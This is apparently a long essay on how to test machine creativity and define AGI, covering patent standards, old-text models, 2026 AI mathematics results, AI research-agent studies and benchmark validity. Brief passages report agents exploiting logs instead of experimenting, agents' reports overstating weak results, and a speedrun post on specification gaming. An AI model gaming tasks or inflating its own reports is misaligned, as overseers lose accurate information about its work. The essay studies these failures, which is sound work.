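In Mark Riedl's Lovelace 2.0 test, from 2014, a human evaluator asks the machine for a type of artefact and sets any constraints that can be put into words. One of Riedl's examples is a story in which a boy falls in love with a girl, aliens abduct the boy, and the girl saves the world with the help of a talking cat. A referee rules out requests that would be unrealistic for an average person. The evaluator decides whether the result meets the constraints, without considering how the machine works, and can then make the next request harder.

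This test is much easier to run, and a machine that only repeats stored stories will soon fail it. But the evaluator supplies the odd combination of boy, aliens and cat, which is a good part of the invention. The result also doesn't have to be historically new, and the referee would rule out a request for a proof of a famous conjecture.

### Observers and patent examiners

A team at Google DeepMind tried to define novelty mathematically. In *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (2024), Hughes, Dennis and colleagues call a system open-ended if an observer finds the things it produces both novel and learnable. The observer sees the first t artefacts and tries to predict artefact number T. Let ℓ(t, T) be the expected error. Then

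$$\textbf{Novelty: } \text{for all } t<T \text{ there is a } T'>T \text{ with } \ell(t,T')>\ell(t,T)$$

$$\textbf{Learnability: } \ell(t',T)<\ell(t,T) \text{ whenever } t<t'<T$$

So if the observer stops watching, later artefacts eventually become harder to predict, but an observer who watches for longer predicts better. Some invented error rates show the difference:

| Sequence | Item 20, after seeing 10 | Item 100, after seeing 10 | Item 100, after seeing 90 |
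|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| A repeating tune | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Aircraft designs | 20% | 40% | 15% |

Only the aircraft designs qualify. The prediction error rises from 20% to 40% for the later design, then falls to 15% with more study. Noise is also unpredictable, but studying it doesn't make it easier to predict.

Hughes and colleagues accept that whether a system is open-ended depends on the observer. An aerospace student might find a series of aircraft designs open-ended, but a mouse couldn't learn from them, and a far more knowledgeable alien wouldn't find them new. That seems reasonable, since whether something is new depends on what the observer already knows. However, the definition applies to endless sequences, so it can't be used to decide whether a single proof or dam is an invention. It also doesn't separately require usefulness. An endless invented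 mythology, in which each chapter builds on the last, could meet the conditions of novelty and learnability if the observer cared about predicting it.

Patent examiners have to judge single inventions. Under European patent law, an invention must be new and involve an inventive step, meaning that it would not have been obvious to a person skilled in the field. This person is a legal fiction with ordinary skill, no inventive talent and access to everything public before the application. Examiners usually look for the closest earlier work, state the technical problem that the invention solves, and ask whether the skilled person would have arrived at the same solution. An invention isn't obvious merely because the skilled person could have arrived at it. If engineering handbooks already recommended honeycomb structures for strengthening walls, a honeycomb dam might be new but obvious.

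American patent law uses a similar standard. It adds that how somebody made an invention doesn't count against it, so examiners can ignore a machine's inner workings, which are central to the Lovelace Test. Courts may also consider whether other people tried to solve the problem and failed.

The inventive step is the most practical of these criteria, but it covers only part of what people mean by invention. European patent law excludes scientific theories and mathematical methods as such, so relativity wouldn't qualify. The skilled person's abilities also change over time. The legal scholar Ryan Abbott has argued that once inventive machines become standard tools, the law should judge obviousness by what those machines can do, and that everything might eventually be obvious. A machine's idea could then fail the test only because every competitor had the same machine.

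### Relativity from old books

In February 2026 Demis Hassabis suggested a test that would avoid the problem of training data. Developers would train a language model only on what people knew up to 1911 and see whether it could discover general relativity, which Einstein published in 1915. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (Zhang, 2026), an article in China's Science and Technology Daily, describes the proposal and several similar attempts. A model that succeeded would be creative in Boden's psychological sense, because the idea would be new to the model, and the idea was historically creative when Einstein had it.

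In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) suggest asking models trained only on old texts for inventions that came later, such as Igor Sikorsky's helicopter patent of 1935 or Turing's 1936 paper on computing machines. Their own model, talkie, has 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and learned from 260 billion tokens (pieces of words) of English books, newspapers, patents and other documents from before 1931. Researchers have to train a new model for such tests because, as *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) warns, telling a current model to forget the last century doesn't reliably remove later knowledge.

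So far they have reported a simpler test. They gave models with no knowledge of digital computers a few example programs in Python and asked for new ones, allowing 100 attempts at each problem. All the correct answers were one-line programs or small changes to the examples. In the best of them, talkie was given a function that encoded a message by shifting each letter five places, and it wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus, which was a sensible use of an inverse but required much less invention than the computer did.

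It was also difficult to keep text from after the cut-off date out of the training data. Old documents can have modern introductions or wrong dates, and talkie had learned about the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) checks for such leaks with 2,344 historical events from 1700 to 2025. If the cut-off has worked, descriptions of events after it should be harder for the model to predict, and the model shouldn't be able to recall those events. A correct answer about an earlier event doesn't prove that the data is free of later text, because the model may have learned the answer from a modern history book.

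Zhang reports that Michael Hla, an independent researcher, trained a model called Machina Mirabilis on texts from before 1900. He then gave it observations that later led to quantum theory and relativity, along with the thought experiment about a person in a lift that helped Einstein towards general relativity. For the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, the model once proposed that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to Einstein's idea of light quanta. But it mostly failed, producing plausible phrases from its period without connecting them to the observations.

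Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, thinks language models lack what this test requires. In *LLMs can’t jump* (2026), he separates three kinds of inference. Deduction goes from "rain makes streets wet" and "it rained" to the conclusion that the street is wet. Induction goes from many rainy days to the rule. Abduction goes from a wet street to a guess at the explanation. Zahavy concludes that Einstein needed abduction to reach general relativity, because he had too little data for induction and nobody can deduce a theory's starting assumptions. He argues that language models could perhaps do the deductions but are "structurally incapable" of making the leap to the assumptions.

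Some evidence supports this. Zhang describes an experiment from July 2026 in which Sendhil Mullainathan, a computer scientist at MIT, and his colleagues gave an AI model many simulated planetary systems that obeyed Newton's law of gravity. The model came up with a different law for each system, and all the laws were wrong.

The failures on old texts are weaker evidence for Zahavy's view than they look. These models are small, and their training text is full of scanning errors. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could eventually gather enough old text to match the first version of ChatGPT, which is far below current systems. Nearly every physicist alive in 1911 also failed to find general relativity. A pass would need careful interpretation too, because Einstein had published important steps towards the theory by 1911 and those papers would be in the training data, so the same model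 would have an easier task with a 1911 cut-off than with a 1906 one.

Other researchers try to prevent recall without giving up modern models. In *AInstein*, Mishra, Sahu and colleagues rewrite known discoveries as puzzles, without the technical terms that might give them away. In *Stress-testing AI Scientists in parallel universes* (2026), the British government research agency ARIA puts AI agents into simulated worlds whose rules they have to work out by experiment. A model can't recall the physics of a newly invented world, but it can find other shortcuts. ARIA found that when agents could see the logs of earlier attempts, they sometimes searched them for the rules instead of doing new experiments.

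### The mathematical results of 2026

Mathematicians have plenty of unsolved problems to test a machine on, so they don't need to wind back the clock. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved a 1946 conjecture by Erdős about how many pairs among a set of points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Quanta Magazine (2026) calls this the first historically significant proof by an AI, and says it brought in ideas from a distant branch of mathematics. But Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work on mathematics, said in Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* that the model hadn't invented anything fundamentally new. The tools already existed, but nobody had used them on this problem. In Boden's terms, the proof was an example of combinational creativity that was also new to history.

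The mathematician Melanie Matchett Wood told Scientific American that people had probably made little progress because they believed the conjecture was true. If so, the model's advantage came partly from trying to disprove the conjecture.

The next results came on 6 October 2026, when OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). They contained solutions or progress on 372 problems, and the company withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day over a sign error. Zvi Mowshowitz explains in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that the model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt for each, so it solved or made progress on about 9% of them. The Xena Project reports in *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) that about 45% of the papers came with proofs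 in Lean, a language in which a program verifies every step, so people can know that a result is correct before anybody understands it.

One of these papers proved the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that, for many optimisation problems, doing even slightly better than a standard approximation method is as hard as solving some of the hardest problems in computer science. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, quotes messages from his wife, Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for as long as he had known her. She found the paper horribly written and said it "invents a completely new bizarre code". In proofs like this one, a code is a way of writing a solution with enough redundancy that a checker can detect errors by reading only a few symbols. The model's code was different from the two she named as familiar, the long code and the short code, and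 was constructed recursively.

Her description is the best evidence so far that a machine has created a new concept. But it is a first impression, from the day of the release, by someone who found much of the paper unclear. She also thought a proof using a more natural code might exist. The case is still strong by the standard of an inventive step, because skilled people had worked on the conjecture for more than twenty years without finding this route. They were also still making progress. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) describes three researchers who hurried to publish their own milestone result when they heard rumours of the AI proof.

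The new code is also a problem for Zahavy's argument. Checking a finished proof requires only deduction, but finding one usually means guessing that some construction will work and trying it. Somebody or something had to propose the code before anyone could deduce anything from it. Guesses about the physical world are still different from guesses about mathematical objects, because no proof can confirm them. So Zahavy could be right about physics even if he underestimates what finding a proof involves.

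A more famous result followed in November. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which extends an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof has 17.4 million lines of Lean code, which would take about 200 days to read at one line per second without stopping. Lean can check whether such a proof is correct, but not whether it contains a new idea or only an enormous amount of skilled work with old ones.

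Some answers were surprising even though the questions were old. The school method for multiplying two square tables of numbers takes about n³ steps for tables with n rows, and many computer scientists were confident that the best possible exponent was 2. In October OpenAI's model found a method with an exponent of 9/4. *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (Aaronson, 2026) describes how OpenAI proved in November that no method could improve on that exponent. Aaronson had never expected proving such a limit to be much easier than solving the P versus NP problem.

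### Tests in machine-learning research

Researchers at Epoch AI built a test called InnovationEval around Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a technique people had recently invented in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. An AI agent has to find a training technique that is new to it and improves a model as much as the human technique does (Owen and Bye 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). The agents could run experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time.

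GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. If the human method had raised a score from 50 to 70, for example, the models would have reached 53 and 50.4. The agents' reports made the results sound better than they were. Two newer models did better without fully matching the human method's gain, but they already knew of the method, so their results are less informative about invention.

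The agents were competing with a method chosen because it had worked. Many human researchers must have tried to improve training in the same period and failed, and Epoch's comparison leaves them out. The test shows that two AI models didn't match one successful human invention, which is a much higher standard than matching a typical researcher. (Most people never invent a training method at all, so failing this test can't by itself show that a machine lacks general intelligence.)

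In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on research questions that had no single score to improve. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect when the data given to a model for tables no longer resembles the data it was built for. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for using the model, separate funds for computing and full access to the web. Researchers who had written the original papers then reviewed the agent's paper as if for a conference.

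They rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6 overall. The agents had done all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, and their first hypotheses closely resembled those of the human authors. But the agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours, after quick tests on small or artificial datasets. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. When automated reviewers criticised the work, the agents added caveats to their claims instead of changing direction. Both finished with more than half of their budget for the model unspent.

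The study was small, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers. They had also spent months on their own answers, which may have made them less open to different ones. But a second run on one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, failed in nearly all the same ways, and the automated reviewers had found many of the same faults as the human ones. Originality wasn't the lowest score, and one paper got 3 out of 4 for it. Kirgis and colleagues disagree among themselves about whether the agents lacked creativity or judgement, but the abandoned hypotheses suggest that poor judgement was a large part of the problem.

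Other tests found only modest novelty. The AI company Prime Intellect had agents improve an optimiser, the procedure that adjusts a model's parameters during training, without internet access. None produced a fundamentally new method, and the successful ingredients all resembled published ones. *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* describes a contest to train an image classifier quickly. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 achieved most of their speedup by shortening the training schedule. Claude Fable, a newer model, introduced new ideas into an existing solution, so it seems to have gone beyond tuning.

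### Solving a problem and choosing one

Almost all of this evidence concerns problems that people had posed. Riemann, Erdős and Khot, who proposed the Unique Games Conjecture, had already decided what was worth proving, and somebody selected the 4,000 problems for OpenAI's model. Human researchers set the questions in the studies by Epoch and by Kirgis and colleagues. The evidence of 2026 that machines can solve posed problems in mathematics is overwhelming, but it doesn't show that a machine can choose a problem worth solving, which Deutsch requires of an AGI.

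Kirgis and colleagues come closest to testing that choice, because their agents had to decide which hypotheses to pursue and when to start again, and the agents did this badly. But the study did not use the unreleased models behind the mathematical results, so differences between the models could partly explain the contrast between the two fields.

Checkable answers probably explain some of it as well. Suppose a system has a 1% chance of finding a proof on each independent attempt. After 500 attempts, the chance of at least one correct proof is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 99%, and Lean can identify it. Without a checker, somebody would have to find the roughly five correct proofs among the 500 attempts. Developers can also use a reliable checker in training to reward a model for correct answers. Epoch's test had a measurable result, but every measurement required an expensive training run. Nobody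 has a similar checker for whether a question is interesting.

Creating a concept is harder to classify, because a new concept can be a step towards solving a posed problem. The code in the Unique Games proof looks like such a concept. According to Zhang, Mullainathan told *Nature* that the model behind the May result had also introduced some small new abstractions, though it relied on ideas from the existing literature. Lean can confirm that a proof using a new concept is correct, but people usually value concepts for their other uses. Évariste Galois developed the idea of a group around 1830 to determine which equations can be solved with a certain kind of formula, and scientists later used groups to classify crystals and particles. If other researchers find uses for the new code in problems that OpenAI's model was not given, that would be much better evidence of a new concept than the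 proof alone. They will first have to understand the proof, and the day after its release Aaronson thought that nobody yet did.

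## What do the definitions leave unspecified?

Someone could accept every proof that OpenAI released in October 2026 and still not know whether to call the model behind them an AGI. More evidence about the model wouldn't necessarily help, because the definitions themselves are incomplete. Before any of them can give a verdict, somebody has to settle at least nine things:

- the comparison class, or which people the system has to match;
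- the task set, and how much each task counts;
- whether the system must already do the tasks or only be able to learn them;
- the threshold, such as "most" tasks or all of them;
- how reliably it must succeed;
- how much time and money it may use;
- which tools and what harness it may have;
- whether physical tasks count;
- the aggregation rule that turns many results into one verdict.

### One system, five definitions

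Suppose a company builds a system called Juniper, which works on a computer and can also control a household robot. Its results are:

| Test | Juniper | People |
|---|---|---|
| Exams in ten professions | Beats the median professional in nine | Ordinary adults fail nearly all of them |
| 100 freelance projects done on a computer | Clients prefer its work in 60 | A hired professional does the same projects |
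| 20 unfamiliar computer games | Reaches an ordinary adult's level in all 20, after 40 hours each | Ordinary adults need 4 hours each; experienced players get much further |
| Facts learned a week earlier | Recalls 10% | Ordinary adults recall 50% |
| 20 household tasks | Completes 2 | Ordinary adults complete 19 |

OpenAI's Charter, DeepMind's "Competent AGI" level and the AGI score can each be used to judge Juniper, and so can two other definitions. *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) quotes Google's description of AGI as AI that is "at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks". *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), which introduced the levels of AGI, discusses the AI researcher Murray Shanahan's definition of AGI as AI that has no fixed speciality but can learn as wide a variety of tasks as people can.

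The next table gives each definition one plausible reading and then changes a single detail. Every verdict reverses, although Juniper stays the same:

| Definition | First reading | Is Juniper an AGI? | Change | And now? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Charter | Only computer work counts | Yes | Physical work counts too | No |
| Google's wording | "Humans" means ordinary adults | Yes | "Humans" means the best person at each task | No |
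| Competent AGI | The ten exams count as one task | No | Each exam counts separately | Yes |
| AGI score | Juniper may not use saved notes | No | It may use them | Yes |
| Shanahan's definition | Practice time is unlimited | Yes | Practice time is the same as for people | No |

### Which people and which tasks

Google's wording doesn't specify which humans a system should be compared with. Juniper does at least as well as an ordinary adult on three of the four kinds of computer-based test, all but memory. But if "humans" means the best person at each task, and those people still beat Juniper at everything, it passes none of the four. Fletcher and Khan mention other possible comparisons, including with a randomly chosen person and with all of humanity. Morris and colleagues compare a system only with adults who have the relevant skill, so for a test of English writing they would exclude people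 who aren't fluent in English.

Majumdar argues that people differ so much in education, culture and access to tools that "human-level" can't serve as a theoretical definition. That seems too strong. Although the choice of sample is debatable, researchers can measure the median of a specified sample, such as the one Burnell and colleagues propose.

The task set matters just as much. To be a Competent AGI, a system must reach the median of skilled adults on most cognitive tasks. Juniper does this in the exams and the freelance projects but not in the games or the memory test, which is two tasks out of four and so not most. But the exams cover ten different professions, so an evaluator could reasonably count each exam separately. Juniper then passes nine exams and the freelance projects, which is 10 tasks out of 13, or 77%.

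How jobs are weighted can also change the result. Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, prefers the term "transformative AI" to AGI, and Fletcher and Khan describe his "Economic Turing Test" for it. An AI agent passes the test for a job if an employer hires it without knowing that it's an AI. By his standard, transformative AI has arrived once AI can pass the test for half of all jobs, weighted by money. A system that could replace every lawyer but no cleaners would score higher with these weights than in a plain count of workers.

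Juniper's 77% is enough only if "most" means more than half. Morris and colleagues refer to passing "the majority" of a benchmark, but then say they expect the required share to be very high, though probably not 100%. They give 90% as an example but decline to choose a number. At 90%, Juniper fails again. It would also fail the top level of generality in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, which requires every human cognitive task. How to combine scores is a similar problem, because an average would let Juniper's exam results make up for its poor memory, while a minimum would not.

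### Learning, cost and reliability

*Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) separates definitions that require a system to do human tasks from those that require it to learn them, "given a reasonable amount of experience". Whether a system meets the second kind can depend on how much experience counts as reasonable. Juniper learned all twenty games, so it meets Shanahan's definition if the games are a fair sample of human tasks and it can practise for as long as it needs. It fails if it gets only the four hours that people need. Shanahan also doesn't specify how long the learning has to last. Juniper forgets most of what it learns within a week, so it might have to relearn each game a month later.

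*Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* also objects that definitions based on doing tasks, such as the one in OpenAI's Charter, count a system's outputs but not their costs. Suppose that in 20 of the 60 projects where clients preferred Juniper's work, the computing cost more than the professional's fee. If Juniper has to be both better and cheaper, it succeeds in only 40 projects out of 100. Hendrycks and colleagues avoid this problem by leaving cost out of their definition of AGI and using a separate term, "Replacement AI", for an AI that does almost all tasks more effectively and affordably than people. There is a similar question about whether speed should count. Burnell and colleagues point out that a programmer will usually get far more use from a system that fixes a bug in a minute than from one that needs six hours.

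Few of the definitions mention reliability. One by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, quoted by Morris and colleagues, requires reliability at least comparable to that of human intelligence, but doesn't specify how to measure it. Burnell and colleagues warn that a system can produce wildly different results when it repeats the same task, especially a complex one. If Juniper did every freelance project three times, clients might prefer all three of its versions in only 45 cases. This inconsistency would matter far more to a client who wants their taxes done than to one who wants a logo and can pick the best of three.

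### Tools and physical work

Juniper falls short of the AGI score's standard because of its memory. If it saved notes every day and searched them later, its recall might rise from 10% to 95%. It would then match a well-educated adult on every computer-based test in the table, if practice time doesn't count. Hendrycks and colleagues would treat the notes as a contortion that hides a weakness, whereas Burnell and colleagues would test Juniper with whatever tools it normally has. Morris and colleagues think the right choice may depend on the task. For instance, to judge whether a self-driving car is safe enough, they would compare it with a driver who has modern safety aids, because that is the realistic alternative.

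The Charter doesn't specify whether physical work counts. Suppose computer work makes up 60% of all economically valuable work, and Juniper outperforms people at 60% of that and at none of the rest. That is most of the work if only computer work counts, but only 0.6 × 60%, or 36%, if physical work counts too. Morris and colleagues took OpenAI's closure of its robotics division in 2021 as a sign that the company didn't mean to include robots.

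Morris and colleagues think physical abilities make a system more general but aren't necessary for AGI. By contrast, *Physical AI* (2026) describes a "physical AGI" that would have to handle a wide range of objects, tools and robot bodies. It also allows human help, so a robot wouldn't fail just because it asked where the coffee was.

If each of the nine settings had only two plausible values, one definition could have up to 512 (2⁹) versions. Most of them will classify a pocket calculator the same way, but they may classify Juniper differently.

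### Vagueness, ambiguity and contested concepts

Some disagreements about Juniper arise because the boundary between general and narrow systems is blurred. A system that could learn any of a thousand occupations would clearly be general. Losing one occupation surely can't change that, so a system that could learn 999 would be general too. But repeating this step often enough leads to the conclusion that a system that can learn only one occupation is general, when it is clearly narrow. This is the sorites paradox, named after the Greek word for a heap, because the same reasoning seems to show that a single grain of sand is a heap. OpenAI's Sam Altman seems to have had such a boundary in mind in a 2024 interview quoted by Scientific American, when he said that he no longer thought of AGI as a moment in time and that he expected people to disagree about the month or even the year it arrived.

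A vague boundary is often harmless, and people can draw a line when they need one. Countries set a voting age, for example, even though people mature gradually.

Ambiguity, where one word has several meanings, needs a different remedy. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (Chen, 2026) describes how the philosopher Rudolf Carnap found it in arguments about probability. Carnap concluded that people were using the word to mean both how strongly evidence supports a claim and how often something happens in the long run. Neither meaning could replace the other, so an argument about "probability" would go wrong unless the speakers made clear which they meant.

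*Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, by J. E. Aguilera Briones, finds much the same problem with AGI. It compares DeepMind's levels, the AGI score and Chollet's efficiency of learning, and concludes that they are different quantities rather than estimates of the same one. Juniper does well in professional exams but learns games ten times more slowly than people do. If one person uses "AGI" to mean breadth of competence and another uses it to mean efficient learning, they can disagree about whether Juniper is an AGI and both be right. Using a separate word for each meaning would help them, whereas a more precise threshold would not.

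Sometimes people keep arguing even after they have distinguished the meanings. Deutsch might agree that Juniper does most computer work well and still deny that it deserves to be called generally intelligent, because it has never chosen a problem for itself. In 1956 the philosopher W. B. Gallie called ideas such as art and democracy "essentially contested concepts". People who understand such a concept well keep disagreeing about where it applies, because using the word also expresses approval.

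Aguilera Briones argues that "intelligence" has several of the features of contested concepts that Gallie described, but leaves open whether it has all of them. One of Gallie's conditions is that rival users of a concept recognise a shared example of it. Human beings are the obvious candidate, although LeCun denies that their intelligence is general. If AGI is even partly a contested concept, more evidence about what machines can do won't settle every dispute about it. It could still settle some, because a machine might eventually meet so many of the rival definitions that their differences no longer mattered.

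### AGI on every reasonable sharpening

A vague term can still be used in precise statements. One approach, which philosophers call supervaluationism, is to consider every reasonable way of making the term exact. Each way is called a sharpening, which for AGI means a complete choice of the nine settings. A system is definitely an AGI if it qualifies on every reasonable sharpening, definitely not one if it qualifies on none, and a borderline case if it qualifies on only some. People arguing about a borderline case should say which sharpening they have in mind.

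Deep Blue isn't an AGI on any reasonable sharpening of the definitions, while Juniper is an AGI on some, such as the Charter's definition restricted to computer work. To be an AGI on all of them, a system would have to learn as fast as people and remember what it learned. It would also have to do housework, work reliably at a reasonable cost, and perhaps choose its own problems.

This approach also allows comparisons without a threshold. Suppose a new version of Juniper recalls 50% of what it learned a week ago and is otherwise unchanged. The new version is at least as close to AGI as the old one under any choice of settings. If it had gained memory but got worse at the exams, which version was closer would depend on the weights.

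The weak point is the word "reasonable", which is itself vague. Someone determined never to call a machine an AGI could keep adding stricter sharpenings and insisting that they were reasonable. Listing the sharpenings before the results are known helps prevent this.

### Definitions that exclude most humans

The sharpenings could be limited to those under which people count as generally intelligent. Some critics complain that many definitions of AGI would exclude most humans. If a system must do anything a human can do, it has to match Einstein at physics and Magnus Carlsen at chess, which no single person could. A typical graduate could not get full marks on the AGI score, and no one person could pass Nilsson's employment test.

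Morris and colleagues have the same difficulty. They write that one can show a system isn't an AGI at a given level just by finding tasks that people can typically do but the system can't do adequately. Applied to individuals, this rule would exclude anyone who never learned to read. Yet in the same paragraph they accept that individual humans are generally intelligent even though they don't perform consistently across all tasks.

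One reply is that people have long used "AGI" for a machine powerful enough to transform the world, which most individuals can't do, so a definition that ordinary people met would be too weak to be interesting. But that seems to be a reason to introduce a second term, not to deny that ordinary people have general intelligence.

The strict standards are still useful when a machine meets them. Full marks on the AGI score, for example, would be strong evidence of general intelligence. A machine that scores 80% might or might not have it, just as someone who fails to finish a marathon may still be able to run. A more moderate standard would be the performance of a median adult after, say, a month's training for each task, since most people don't know the rules of chess but could learn them.

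### The case for waiting

In June 2026 the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving compared AGI to the San Francisco Bay Area as a driver's destination. Someone driving there from New York can head west for days without knowing whether a particular suburb counts as part of the Bay Area, because the vagueness causes no trouble until they get close.

The Bay Area comparison works well for a term with a blurred boundary but less well for an ambiguous one. Someone who sets out for Portland without knowing whether it's the one in Maine or the one in Oregon may head in the wrong direction from the start. AGI is more like Portland than the Bay Area if breadth of competence and efficient learning call for different research.

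Luke Muehlhauser had made a related case for waiting in *What is AGI?*, which MIRI published in 2013. He pointed out that people often do useful work on things they haven't defined precisely, such as numbers and self-driving cars. He chose Nilsson's employment test as a provisional definition and expected to pick a new one within twenty years, as AGI drew nearer.

Muehlhauser's best argument is that early definitions have a poor record. In 1976 the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that a computer that played chess at grandmaster strength would bring people very close to an ultra-intelligent machine. Muehlhauser admitted that in the 1960s he might have thought the same of a self-driving car. Google later built one using what he called "cheats", such as mapping almost every road in detail beforehand. A precise definition written in the 1960s might have chosen a task that turned out not to require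 general intelligence.

However, waiting to define AGI more precisely makes less sense as AGI gets closer. Some people already think that AGI has arrived while others think it is decades away, and they often cite much the same systems. We would expect this disagreement if the boundary of AGI is blurred and current systems are near it, or if people use the word to mean different things.

### The case for precision

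Carnap called the replacement of an inexact everyday concept with a more exact one "explication". Chen explains that Carnap thought it better to ask whether the new concept was more satisfactory than its rivals, since it made little sense to ask whether it was right or wrong. Carnap required the new concept to be similar to the old one, exact, fruitful (useful for stating general laws) and as simple as the other three requirements allow.

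Carnap's example was "fish". In everyday use, the word once also covered whales and dolphins. Zoologists replaced that concept with a narrower one that excluded them because it was more useful for science. The new concept was less similar to the old meaning, but it still worked in most cases.

Chen applies these requirements to six definitions of intelligence. The time someone takes to run 100 metres would be a simple and exact definition, but it has almost nothing to do with what people mean by the word. IQ scores come much closer to that meaning and have been fruitful in research on humans. But an IQ-based definition would leave out infants and anyone else who can't take the test, and developers could train a system on each part of the test without making it any more capable elsewhere. Chen prefers to define intelligence as the ability to predict the future accurately and to benefit from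 those predictions.

Even if that is a good account of intelligence, it doesn't specify how much intelligence a machine needs to be an AGI. Carnap distinguished concepts that sort things into classes, such as "fish", from those that compare them, such as "warmer", and those that measure them, such as temperature. He thought the measuring concepts were generally the most useful to science. This suggests researchers might do better to measure particular abilities than to argue about whether a system is an AGI. But someone who has promised to act when AGI arrives still has to decide whether a system qualifies.

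The framework in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, called DAF-AGI, is for people in that position. It rates definitions as low, partial or high on five criteria: whether people could turn the definition into a test, whether it requires breadth, whether it is clear about autonomy, whether it specifies the comparison, and whether its results remain comparable over time. The ratings are:

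| Definition | Testable | Requires breadth | Clear on autonomy | Clear comparison | Stable over time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better than humans at many tasks | Partial | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| OpenAI's Charter | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| DeepMind's levels | Partial | High | High | Partial | Partial |
| AGI score | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |
| Chollet's learning efficiency | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |

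The framework also records who wrote the definition, who has an interest in the verdict, who certifies it and who can change it. It doesn't score these, because having an interest in a definition doesn't make the definition wrong.

Aguilera Briones then applied the framework to the claim that existing systems are AGIs because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Only the first definition in the table could support this claim. The Charter's definition was inconclusive without evidence about how much human work the systems could replace, and the other three didn't support the claim. The evidence came from sources published in 2024 and 2025, so these conclusions don't apply to the systems of late 2026.

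One person chose the definitions, wrote the criteria and assigned the ratings, and Aguilera Briones acknowledges that independent raters might disagree. The first definition in the table combines common claims, and nobody had proposed it in those words. Some ratings are also debatable. For example, the AGI score is rated "high" for testability, which under the framework's rules means that other people can in principle reproduce the result. Yet Hendrycks and colleagues expect different graders to make their own estimates.

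The ratings are also based on the assumption that a definition is meant to settle public claims. Aguilera Briones notes that more false alarms could be acceptable if a definition is meant to trigger safety measures early. The framework is therefore more useful as a list of questions than as a ranking.

It does supply a good argument against waiting too long. In the claim about well-educated adults, people chose the tasks after the systems existed. Juniper's developer could likewise decide, after seeing the results, to count each of the ten exams separately, and a critic could decide that housework is essential. If they had agreed on the settings before testing Juniper, neither could have chosen them to get a particular verdict. They might still have settled on a poor test, as Good did with chess, but they could correct it openly before testing the next system.

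## How does a vague target affect benchmark design?

A benchmark settles many of the questions that a definition of AGI leaves open. Its designers choose the tasks, the scoring rule and often the people to compare machines with, usually before the systems it will test exist. That provides the advance agreement that Juniper's developer and critics lacked. But the designers may have chosen badly, and if they started from a vague concept, they have little to check their choices against.

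### From a concept to a public claim

*The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) describes how a concept becomes a score, using a scheme that Hanna Wallach and colleagues adapted from the social sciences. It starts with a background concept, such as mathematical ability, which includes everything that different people mean by the term. A software engineer might want to know how accurate a model will be in a particular program, while a cognitive scientist might want to know how closely it resembles a human mathematician. The designers must then choose one definition for one purpose. From that definition they build a set of tasks and a scoring rule, which produce the scores. Finally, someone uses the scores to make a claim about the model.

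*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) uses GSM8K, a popular benchmark of school mathematics, as an example. The concept it is meant to measure is multi-step mathematical reasoning. The task is to give short answers to word problems, and the score is the share of answers that exactly match the correct ones.

A model may reason soundly but misread a word problem or make an arithmetic mistake. It may also get the right answer because the problem was in its training data. Models score much lower on newly written problems of the same kind, which suggests that this has happened. Even a perfect score would only measure school mathematics, so anyone who reports it as a measure of general logical reasoning needs further evidence.

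A benchmark's construct validity is how well it measures what it is supposed to measure. This is hard to check for reasoning because, unlike weight, reasoning has no reference standard. Researchers have to rely on indirect evidence, such as whether the tasks cover all the important parts of the concept, whether the scores predict performance outside the test, and whether the test agrees more closely with other tests of the same concept than with tests of different ones. All of these checks need a definition of the concept. For example, if researchers haven't decided whether reasoning includes arithmetic, they can't tell whether a wrong sum is a failure of reasoning or a flaw in the test.

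### What reviewers found in existing benchmarks

Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks for language models, all from papers at leading AI conferences up to 2024. Some of their results were:

| What the benchmark's designers did | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defined what they were measuring | 78.2% |
| Gave evidence that the benchmark was valid | 53.4% |
| Compared the results with a human baseline | 32.4% |
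| Used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty | 16.0% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |

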